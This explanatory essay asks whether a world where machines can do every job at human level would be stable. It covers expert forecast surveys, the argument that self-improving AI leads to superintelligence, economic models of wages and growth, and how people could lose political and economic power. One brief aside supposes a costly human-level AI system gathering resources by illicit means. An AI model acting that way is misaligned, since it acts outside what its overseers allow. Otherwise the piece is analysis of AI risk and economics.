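# Human-level machine intelligence: would a world where machines can do every job be stable?

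## What does it mean for machines to match human workers, and for such a world to be stable?

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which machines can do every job a person can, at lower cost. Researchers have polled experts about it for more than fifteen years, mostly to learn when it might arrive. People disagree about what would happen afterwards. Some expect the world to stay at this stage, with machines as very capable tools and people still in charge. Others argue that this stage cannot last, because machines that can do every job can also do AI research. On this view, they will help build better machines, which will build still better ones, until they produce superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good published an early version of this argument in 1965. Many who accept it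 add that only two outcomes are possible, a superintelligence whose aims fit what people want or one whose aims do not.

Whether such a world would be stable depends a good deal on what "human level" and "stable" mean, and people use both terms in several ways.

### What counts as human level

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines "high-level" machine intelligence, also abbreviated HLMI, as the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The core wording comes from a 2016 survey, whose results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

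Under the definition, respondents should ignore parts of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption". If a hospital keeps its human radiographers for twenty years after a machine could do their work more cheaply, that does not delay HLMI. For narrower tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" more exactly, to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to.

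Without the exclusion for jurors, machines might, for trivial reasons, be unable to reach the threshold. *Human-Level AI* (AI Impacts, 2014) gives the example of waiters. If a few diners insist on a human waiter, machines cannot entirely take over the job, even though the remaining human waiters make little difference to the world.

The more important condition for HLMI is that the machines are cheaper than people. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the surveys, distinguishes a machine that can match a person at any cost from one that can do so for what a person costs. A system that needed ten billion dollars a year to do one employee's work would be human-level only in the first sense. It might still alarm people and gather resources by illicit means, but it would not replace any workers, and no laboratory would staff its offices with copies of it.

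Requiring machines to match people at "every task" also makes HLMI a minimum standard. AI Impacts points out that by the time a machine is as good as people at the last skill, it will be much better than them at many others. A world "at human level" in the survey's sense would therefore already contain machines that outperform everyone at many tasks, rather than artificial colleagues of ordinary talent.

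Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The same exclusions and instruction about feasibility apply. As worded, the two definitions differ only in that one covers tasks and the other covers jobs.

Other definitions require less. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, sets a threshold in between, at machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task.

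Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers to describe artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a scale. It starts at "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including devising a new scientific theory, and superintelligence goes beyond that.

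| Threshold | How much work | Compared with whom | Must it be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | every task | human workers | yes |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | every occupation | human workers | yes |
| HLMI, looser sense (Müller and Bostrom) | most professions | a typical person | no |
| HLMI, 2019 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | the median paid worker | no |
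| Minimal AGI (Legg, in The Decoder) | cognitive tasks that most people perform | most people | no |

HLMI without further comment means the strict version in the top row.

These thresholds mostly concern what machines can do, not how people would use them or what aims the machines would have. A tool is an AI system that answers questions or carries out bounded tasks and leaves the choice of action to people. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. If asked to find a drug for a disease, a tool would list candidate molecules, while an agent would order the tests, read the results and decide what to try next. An AI system is aligned if its aims fit what the relevant people want, and misaligned otherwise. People disagree about whether that means the developer, the user, a government or everybody.

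### The forecasts and how they have aged

Between 5 and 24 October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at a leading AI venue in the previous year. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and the one for full automation of labour reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. People often call 2047 and 2116 the median forecasts, which is fair if they mean the midpoints of the averaged curves rather than the middle respondent's answers.

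The 69-year gap between the two milestones is strange because they are nearly identical. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The gap exceeded sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but it contradicts the survey question, in which respondents were told to think of feasibility. In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that some respondents thought of adoption anyway. They also write that "occupations" may have made people picture physical work in a way that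 "tasks" did not.

The order of the questions may also have contributed to the gap. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, before they reached the question about all occupations. Perhaps thinking about specific jobs makes full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

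Even for HLMI alone, the form of the question changed the answer. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also estimated the timing indirectly, by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it and projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This makes the 2116 date for full automation look like the outlier, though an estimate for one's own field is hardly a test of whether machines can do every job. The experts' dates shift by seven decades when "task" becomes "occupation", so they do not have a settled view of the timing.

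The survey also covered what comes after HLMI, which bears more directly on stability. Respondents read a short version of the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 10% probability that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years after HLMI, and 60% after thirty years. These 2023 answers imply that a human-level stage would very likely last at least two years and could quite possibly last a generation.

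The forecast date for HLMI was thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that includes the words "sooner than we thought".

AI progress has also been faster than many forecasters expected. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

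Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had been more bullish than most, also underestimated its progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI systems to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and they did so in April. Forecasts were furthest off on the great unsolved problems of mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, and those surveyed in December 2024 expected it in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

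This should surely move estimated dates for HLMI somewhat earlier, but the evidence is lopsided. Todd found the largest errors on measures of computer work, especially mathematics and code. HLMI also includes installing the wiring in a new house, which the 2023 respondents placed 17 years off. Most forecasters were also cautious about the economy, expecting no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. Because HLMI is defined by what is feasible, machine ability can be far ahead of what employers do with it.

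Legg's own milestone looks much closer. In September 2026, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Minimal AGI requires only the cognitive tasks of most people, with no physical work and no condition on price, while HLMI requires every task. The gap between 2028 and 2047 therefore doesn't show that the forecast date has dropped by two decades. In the earlier interview covered by The Decoder, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

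Differing definitions of AGI cause the same trouble when people argue about whether it already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed. Legg disagreed. DeepMind counts a system as AGI only if it has all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. OpenAI defines AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work, and 凤凰网 reported that Legg doubted Astra met even that definition. But Sarma and colleagues found that even when people use the same definition, have similar training and look at the same data, they often reach very different conclusions.

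### What it would mean for the stage to last

"Stable" is just as hard to define. In the strict sense, a state is stable if it returns to itself after a disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl, for example, rolls back on its own after a nudge. Its stability has limits, since a hard enough knock sends it over the rim.

A maintained state lasts only while someone keeps working to preserve it. A lawn can look the same for fifty years if its owner keeps mowing it, but the grass is always growing, and if the owner stops, the lawn will be overgrown by the end of the summer.

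An absorbing state is one that a system never leaves once it enters. The term comes from probability theory and doesn't imply that the state is good or bad. A broken egg is in an absorbing state, and so is a disease that vaccination has permanently wiped out.

These differences matter most when a maintained state can turn into an absorbing one, which the world cannot leave. Suppose that people hold machine ability at human level by agreement, and that each year there is a 2% chance that the agreement fails and the world enters an absorbing state. The chance that the agreement still stands after *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 49% after 35 years and 13% after a century. An arrangement can therefore be quite safe in any given year and still be likely to fail in the long run. This calculation assumes a constant yearly risk. If the people maintaining the arrangement get better at it and the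 risk keeps shrinking fast enough, it may last indefinitely.

Stability could refer to the level of machine ability or to the society around the machines, including wages, growth, and who makes the decisions. One can be stable without the other. Machine ability might stay the same for a hundred years while people slowly lose control of an economy that no longer needs their labour. Or society might be in good order until the machines improve again.

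### The argument that it cannot last

The case against a lasting human-level stage has six steps. Each has its critics.

1. Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. *Critics doubt that machines will get there across the board, physical and social work included.*
2. AI research is a job, so machines can do that too, and can improve their own successors. *The reply is that research also depends on hardware, experiments and time, which a larger supply of machine researchers does not provide.*
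3. Nothing technical stops ability at the human level. *Some critics expect a limit at or near it, for instance because machines learn so much of what they know from human work.*
4. Competition between companies and between states prevents anyone from stopping on purpose. *Against this, critics hold that developers and governments can agree on a halt and enforce it.*
5. Superintelligence, once it exists, decides the outcome. *Critics answer that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people, institutions or many rival AI systems would still have a share in what happens.*
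6. The aims of that superintelligence either fit ours or they do not. *Critics reject the either-or, because alignment may come in degrees and because people do not all want the same thing.*

The strict definition of HLMI covers every task, so machines that meet it could presumably do AI research too. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish automating production, which lets machines make more machines, from automating research and development, which lets machines make better ones. Under looser definitions, a world could have automated production for some time without automated research, because machines that do most professions as well as a typical person might still be poor at AI research. Machines might also take over AI research, which happens largely at a computer, well before they can fix a boiler. In that case, the argument could begin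 to apply before the world reached HLMI.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading companies. The sample was small, and the researchers who named this risk were not necessarily predicting that it would happen.

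The first four steps support the claim that the human-level stage ends. The last two describe what replaces it, so someone can accept that the stage is short but reject the idea that only two outcomes are possible. The implications for stability also depend on which step someone rejects. Someone who thinks machines will never do every job believes that the stage never begins. If there is a technical ceiling at human level, and society can absorb the shock of reaching it, the human-level world could be a stable state in the full sense, because ability would stay at that level without anyone's effort. If only a treaty or a law prevents further progress, that world is a maintained state, and how long it lasts depends on the people who maintain it. Those who accept all six steps usually consider superintelligence an absorbing state, whatever its aims turn out to be.

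## If machines stayed at human level, would wages and growth settle?

If machine ability reached human level and stayed there, the economy would still change, because machines could keep getting cheaper and more numerous. Economists have built several models of such a world. In most of them, growth settles at a steady rate, often a very high one, and wages end up near the cost of running a machine. Economists disagree about whether wages then stay there or keep falling.

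### From helping workers to replacing them

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard growth model and added machines that can stand in for a worker. Output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K, such as factories, roads and education:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Mᶜ

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers. As long as computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise in step with output per person.

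As computers get cheaper, a machine worker eventually becomes as good an investment as an ordinary computer. From then on, firms can add labour by buying machines, so a person's work is worth only as much as a machine's, and that value falls with the price of computers. If the price halves every two years, wages do too, and Hanson notes that they could drop below what a person needs to live on.

In Hanson's worked case, the population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. The economy grows 4.3% a year without machine workers, doubling every 16 years, and 45% a year with them, doubling every 18 months. The difference comes from labour, which has an exponent of 0.25 and, with machine workers, can grow as fast as cheaper computers allow instead of only as fast as the human population.

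None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people. Hanson makes this point in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a plain-language version of the argument published in IEEE Spectrum. The article compares jobs to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. When machines take over a job, they displace the people who did it but make the remaining jobs more valuable. Wages can therefore rise for a long time, then fall suddenly when machines become able to do a large group of jobs that require about the same level of ability. In a version of the model with many kinds of job, Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

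Hanson pointed to an extrapolation of long-run economic history to show that such growth rates are not absurd. Its median date for the economy to start doubling every one to two years was around 2025, but growth has not reached that rate. This counts against the extrapolation more than against the model, since machines do not yet do most jobs.

### Why compute sets the wage

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo presents a newer model. He assumes that any kind of work can be done with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. This includes physical work, and "compute" here includes the energy that the machines use.

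Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay constant while the economy grows. Bottleneck work includes energy, food, deliveries and science. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and, possibly, academic economics.

Firms eventually automate all of the bottleneck work. If they left some of it entirely to people, the automated parts of the economy would expand while the human part stayed the same size and held everything back. The price of that human work would rise until it was worth spending compute on. After that, apart from a limited contribution from supplementary work,

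output = A × (compute + human labour measured in compute)

where A is now the output that one unit of compute yields. Before automation, people and computers multiplied each other's output. Now they merely add to it. A worker contributes exactly as much as the compute that the worker saves, and in a competitive market that is the wage. Supplementary work offers no way round this, because once people who did it cost more than the compute to replace them, firms would automate it as well.

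Suppose a machine can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $2 of compute. A firm that pays a bookkeeper $30 an hour will lose its customers to one that uses the machine, so the wage cannot stay much above $2. But the bookkeeper can still find work at about $2 an hour.

Someone who is worse than the machine at everything can still find work because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each party does the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose the machine costs $2 an hour and can process 100 invoices or draw 10 garden plans in that time. Competition then drives the price to 2 cents per invoice and 20 cents per plan. A person who can process 50 invoices or draw one plan in an hour will choose invoices, because they pay $1 an hour, half the machine's hourly cost, while plans pay only 20 cents.

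Because wages track the cost of compute while total compute keeps growing, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the upper estimate, eight billion brains would together perform only about 10²⁸. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of compute.

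In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster, at the growth rate of compute multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 10% a year and β is 2, output grows 15% a year. Growth does not accelerate, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so better technology does not speed it up.

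### Would the ceiling keep falling?

Hanson and Restrepo both tie wages to machines but disagree about whether wages settle. In Restrepo's model, the compute that a job requires and the output that a unit of compute is worth both eventually stop falling, so wages level off. In Hanson's model, computers keep getting cheaper forever, and wages fall with them. Both outcomes are consistent with machine ability staying the same, since computers can get cheaper without becoming more capable.

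The recent trend looks more like Hanson's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the bookkeeper's $2 ceiling would fall to about 15 cents in a year. The measurements come from tests of mathematics, science and games, so they may not carry over to bookkeeping, let alone plumbing. Nor can any cost fall thirteenfold a year for very long.

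What 15 cents would buy depends on other prices. In an economy full of machines, many goods would be cheap, but food needs land and energy, which machines need too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* mainly argues that if labour and capital can multiply while land cannot, each additional worker, human or machine, adds less than the one before. Better technology can make up for that for a long time, but presumably not for ever, since growth of even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years.

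Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Machine workers prevent this recovery, because the labour supply no longer shrinks when people cannot live on their wages. Wages can then fall as low as the cost of a machine's energy, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Epoch AI's essay gives a one-in-three chance that wages crash below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These are one author's guesses, and they cover only wages; people could also live on dividends or state benefits.

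The optimistic reply is that compute might be scarce. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that comparative advantage will protect good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. This fits Restrepo's model, in which the ceiling on a wage is the value of the best alternative use of the compute, whatever the electricity costs. If an hour of compute could earn $100 designing drugs, nobody would use it for bookkeeping for less, and the bookkeeper's ceiling would be $100.

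Compute may well be scarce at first. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, far fewer than the world's human workers, but the same memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models. A shortage would also give investors a reason to add compute, so the high ceiling on wages would last only if something prevented them, such as a law or a lack of sites and power.

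Economists have good reason to trust two rules that conflict when machines can do every job. The first is that when more workers arrive, employers find things for them to do, and wages hold up in the long run. The second is that when demand for a product rises, manufacturers make more of it and the cost per unit falls. Both rules apply to a machine worker, because it is both a worker and a product. The first implies that an hour of its labour should keep selling for, say, $30, while the second implies that the hour should eventually cost $2 to produce. But people who can make something for $2 and sell it for $30 will keep making more of it.

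That leaves three possibilities. Wages could fall to the cost of machines, as they do in Hanson's model. A shortage could keep machines expensive, as the optimists hope. Or the gap between wages and machine costs could persist, and investors would put everything they can into building machines, making the economy grow at an unprecedented pace. Someone who expects ordinary wages, cheap machines and ordinary growth together has to explain why investors would pass up the $28.

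### Growth without workers

The simplest model of a fully automated economy has one input. Output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each unit of machines produces in a year. The owners save a share s of output and turn it into new machines, while a fraction d of the old ones wears out. The stock therefore changes by sAK − dK a year, and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

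growth = sA − d

If s = 0.3, A = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the economy grows 5% a year. If A = 1, it grows 20% a year. Doubling A quadruples growth because the owners build twice as many new machines while the old ones wear out no faster. In an ordinary economy, capital alone cannot sustain growth like this. With a fixed number of workers, each additional machine has fewer people to operate it and adds less. If machines can operate the machines, each additional one adds as much as the last.

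Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive almost the same economy from a model in which machines take over tasks one after another. After full automation, output is A(K + L), so a unit of human labour produces as much as a unit of capital, and the wage stays at A. With the same values for A and d as in the 5% example, their simulated economy grows 18% a year. It grows faster only because households respond to the high return on machines by saving 56% of output instead of 30%.

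On the way to full automation, wages rise before they fall. Machines first take over tasks that were a poor use of scarce human time, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, so many people compete for the few tasks left that wages fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%, before automation is complete.

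If wages do follow this path, two centuries of rising pay are poor evidence about what happens at the end of it. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation would still raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as labour's share of income falls. They also estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These findings are consistent with wages collapsing at full automation.

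Restrepo finds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This seems to contradict the collapse, but Restrepo's comparison is with an economy in which compute does no work. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation if technology is otherwise the same. So workers may earn at least as much as they would in a world without machines, but far less than they did shortly before machines took over the last tasks. Restrepo's result fails if workers in the zone have to compete with machines for land or minerals.

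Korinek and Suh's formula still works if L is zero, and an economy with no human workers grows at the same long-run rate as one with billions of them. It does not need human customers either. If the owners consumed nothing and saved everything, growth would rise to A − d, or 40% a year in the example above, with machine firms buying from one another. People matter to such an economy only as owners. Hanson points out that human incomes could grow very fast while wages collapsed, if people kept a constant share of the capital. Someone who owns no capital would get none of that growth without redistribution, and whether people could still insist on it is partly a political question.

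### What might keep human work valuable

Some of these conclusions depend on machines doing everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy with one essential physical task that no machine can do, and proves that, under a common form of production function, labour's share of income settles above zero. If that share is 30%, the workforce is constant and compute grows 10% a year, output and wages both grow 7% a year. Growth is slower than under full automation, but workers benefit from it indefinitely. By the strict definition, though, this world has not reached HLMI. A society that automated office work but not plumbing could have steady growth and rising wages, though office workers would have to move into jobs such as plumbing.

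The wage ceiling also assumes that one machine can replace one worker. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) instead models people who work in teams. Its example has six coders who write badly, six writers who code badly and two coordinators who do both badly but help the others work together. A mixed team produces much more than a coder alone. Firms can run copies of an AI system at a cost of 1 each.

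When the AI system only matches the average person working alone, all fourteen people keep their jobs. The coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, still nearly three times the cost of a copy, because no copy matches a specialist at the specialist's own task. When the AI system surpasses everyone at both tasks, but not at coordination, their wages fall to 0.39, well below the cost of a copy. Imas and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Still, they suggest that the cost of compute may not limit wages at Legg's "minimal AGI" but may limit them sharply by the time machines meet the stricter definition.

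Human work could also keep its value because people want a human to do it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but people still watch humans play. Some buyers prefer furniture that a person made, and a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel grief. The definition of HLMI does not cover such tasks, so these jobs could exist even in a world that fully meets it.

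Jobs that only humans can do can keep wages growing if there are enough of them. Hanson tried a version of his model in which exclusively human services keep an exponent of 0.05. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output. As a rough illustration, suppose that wages are two-thirds of income today, the economy grows tenfold, and people spend 5% of their income on human services. Total pay for that work would equal half of today's economy, or about three-quarters of what all workers earn now. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

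Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked a human touch. In Restrepo's view, enough additional compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, so the ceiling applies to these jobs again. This central disagreement is more about people's tastes than about machines. Athletes' and priests' jobs are probably safer than doctors', since patients mostly want to get well. Tastes can also change, and people might come to admire a symphony because no human could have composed it.

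Finally, people may think it wrong to leave some decisions to machines, such as a prison sentence or an order to fire a weapon, even if a machine would decide better. How long this protects human work depends on the reason. People who believe that only a person may judge another person will not change their minds when machines improve, but those who object because they think human judges make fewer terrible mistakes eventually will. Either way, moral objections are likely to preserve only a modest number of jobs, because most paid workers today do not make such decisions.

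### How steady the steady path is

In these models, growth returns to a steady rate after a shock, but output does not return to its earlier path. Suppose a war destroys half the machines in the Y = AK economy. Growth resumes at 5% a year, because the growth rate does not depend on the number of machines. But output stays permanently at half of what it would have been without the war.

The economy also could not grow like this forever. Going from the 10²¹ operations a second that Restrepo gives for today's computers to the eventual limit of 10⁵⁴ would take about 110 doublings, or about 220 years if compute doubled every two years. Korinek and Suh model an economy in which some input, such as minerals, is in fixed supply. Capital builds up to a certain level and stops, and wages fall further, to the minimum return that investors require. At the rates of impatience and depreciation they use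 elsewhere, that minimum is 0.14, compared with wages of 0.5 under full automation without the shortage. This outcome is bleak for anyone who lives on wages, but it is stable in the full sense, because an economy that lost half of its machines would rebuild them and return to the same level of capital.

The more immediate threat to steady growth is that technology may not improve at a rate independent of the economy. Hanson assumes that it does, which gives steady growth of 45% a year, and says the aim was a conservative estimate. When Hanson instead lets technology improve with production experience, the results become very sensitive to the exponent on human labour. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates indefinitely instead of settling at a steady rate.

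Korinek and Suh's steady 18% growth likewise depends on A staying constant. When they let machines do the research that raises A, and automation goes far enough, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy can do that, but the result means that growth no longer settles at a steady rate. Restrepo's model avoids this outcome, even with fully automated science, because it takes the growth of compute as given. So a human-level economy can settle as long as its machines do little to speed up their own improvement.

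## Would people keep control of an economy that did not need their work?

If machines stayed at human level and the economy grew at a steady rate, most people would live on dividends or state benefits instead of wages. Both depend on rules about who owns what and who pays tax, and such rules last only while people with power uphold them. The main reason to doubt that they would last is that workers, taxpayers and soldiers have had influence largely because companies and governments needed them.

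### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because no institution can run without human labour and thought. A king, for example, cannot let all the farmers starve, because they grow his food. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

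Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received about 60% of output for more than a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas bring a customer coffee because the customer has money, and most customers have money because they do useful work. Once machines do the work, the money goes to whoever owns them, and firms produce what the owners want. Firms would also let AI systems make more of their decisions, such as whom to hire and where to invest, because a firm that waited for a person to approve everything would lose to faster rivals. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software, which speeds up the change. The prospect of automation speeds it up too, since few people will spend years training for a job that machines are about to take.

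People could direct a shrinking share of economic activity and still be comfortable, perhaps even richer than they are today. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to buy necessities because machine-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Because rulers needed educated workers and willing soldiers, they had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines earn the taxable income, run the offices and do the work of soldiers and police, governments would depend less on citizens in all of these ways at once. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing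 law means.

A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems can write, pass on and respond to ideas themselves, so a harmful ideology could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence over the states they live in. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Ideas that circulate only among machines do people no harm unless the machines act on them.

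People could try to fix trouble in one of these areas by using another. If they lose their wages, for instance, the government can pay them an income, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion, and that the loss of control could become effectively irreversible. All of this could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked.

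*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But most of the mechanism requires only human-level AI. A government can replace its tax inspectors with machines that are just as good and cheaper. Further progress matters more for the extreme scenarios, in which laws and markets become too complicated for anyone to follow, but even those might require only a very large number of fast, human-level machines.

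### The example of oil states

Every government so far has needed its people, but some need them less than others. Drago and Laine (2025) begin *The Intelligence Curse* with states that depend on oil or minerals for income. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce income and can threaten those organisations' hold on power, by voting or by rebelling. A government with oil money has less need for the income its people produce. Economists call the result the resource curse, in which countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies.

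Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on many more countries. A government that taxed AI companies would gain little revenue from educating its citizens, just as better schools do not increase oil production. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine propose treating a rise in the corporate tax share towards these oil shares as a warning sign.

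The record of oil states is more mixed than the word "curse" implies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a person, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take these figures from the researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by what rulers think they must do to stay in power. If they are right, even Oman offers little reassurance, because a ruler with machine police would have less to fear from the public.

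Norway is better evidence that votes and property rights could survive. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and the country was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for countries that reach human-level AI with strong institutions, but most people live in countries with weaker institutions than Norway's.

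However, Norway still depends on its citizens, who staff its hospitals, courts and army and produce most of its tax revenue. AI could replace them in all of these roles, and unlike oil it would not run out, so its owners would have no reason to prepare for a time when they needed workers again. Retired people are a closer parallel in one respect, since they do little paid work and still keep their votes and pensions. But workers have a reason to honour that arrangement because they expect to retire one day, and a fully automated economy would have no such workers.

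The likelihood of the bad outcome is still a matter of judgement. Drago and Laine expect it unless people act to prevent it. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes a similar collapse of democratic institutions after human-level AI but calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very harmful outcome.

### When money can buy talent

In a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine, who also writes as L Rudolf L, argues that money will matter more once machines make everything cheap, though some people expect it to matter less. Today, a rich investor who wants results has to find talented people. They are rare and hard to recognise, and many of the best care more about their own work than about money. An investor can run as many copies of an equally talented AI system as they can afford, and it will work on whatever they choose. A venture capital fund could start hundreds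 of companies without having to find founders.

Money would therefore buy more than it does now, while a gifted person without money could achieve less. Most of the routes outsiders have taken to power, including business, science and political thought, would close. Politics might stay open longer, since voters may want a human politician. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would redistribute the capital. They rely on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which concludes that all large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. The best outcome they expect by default is a world like a much richer but more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well and their standing depends on what their parents owned when machines took over the work. People in countries without AI companies might not get even that, since states seldom pay benefits to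 foreigners.

Many people would gladly accept this world if the alternative were poverty, and providing it would take little generosity from the owners. If the economy grew 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, it would be 27 times its present size after twenty years, and a 4% tax on output would then raise more than the whole economy produces today.

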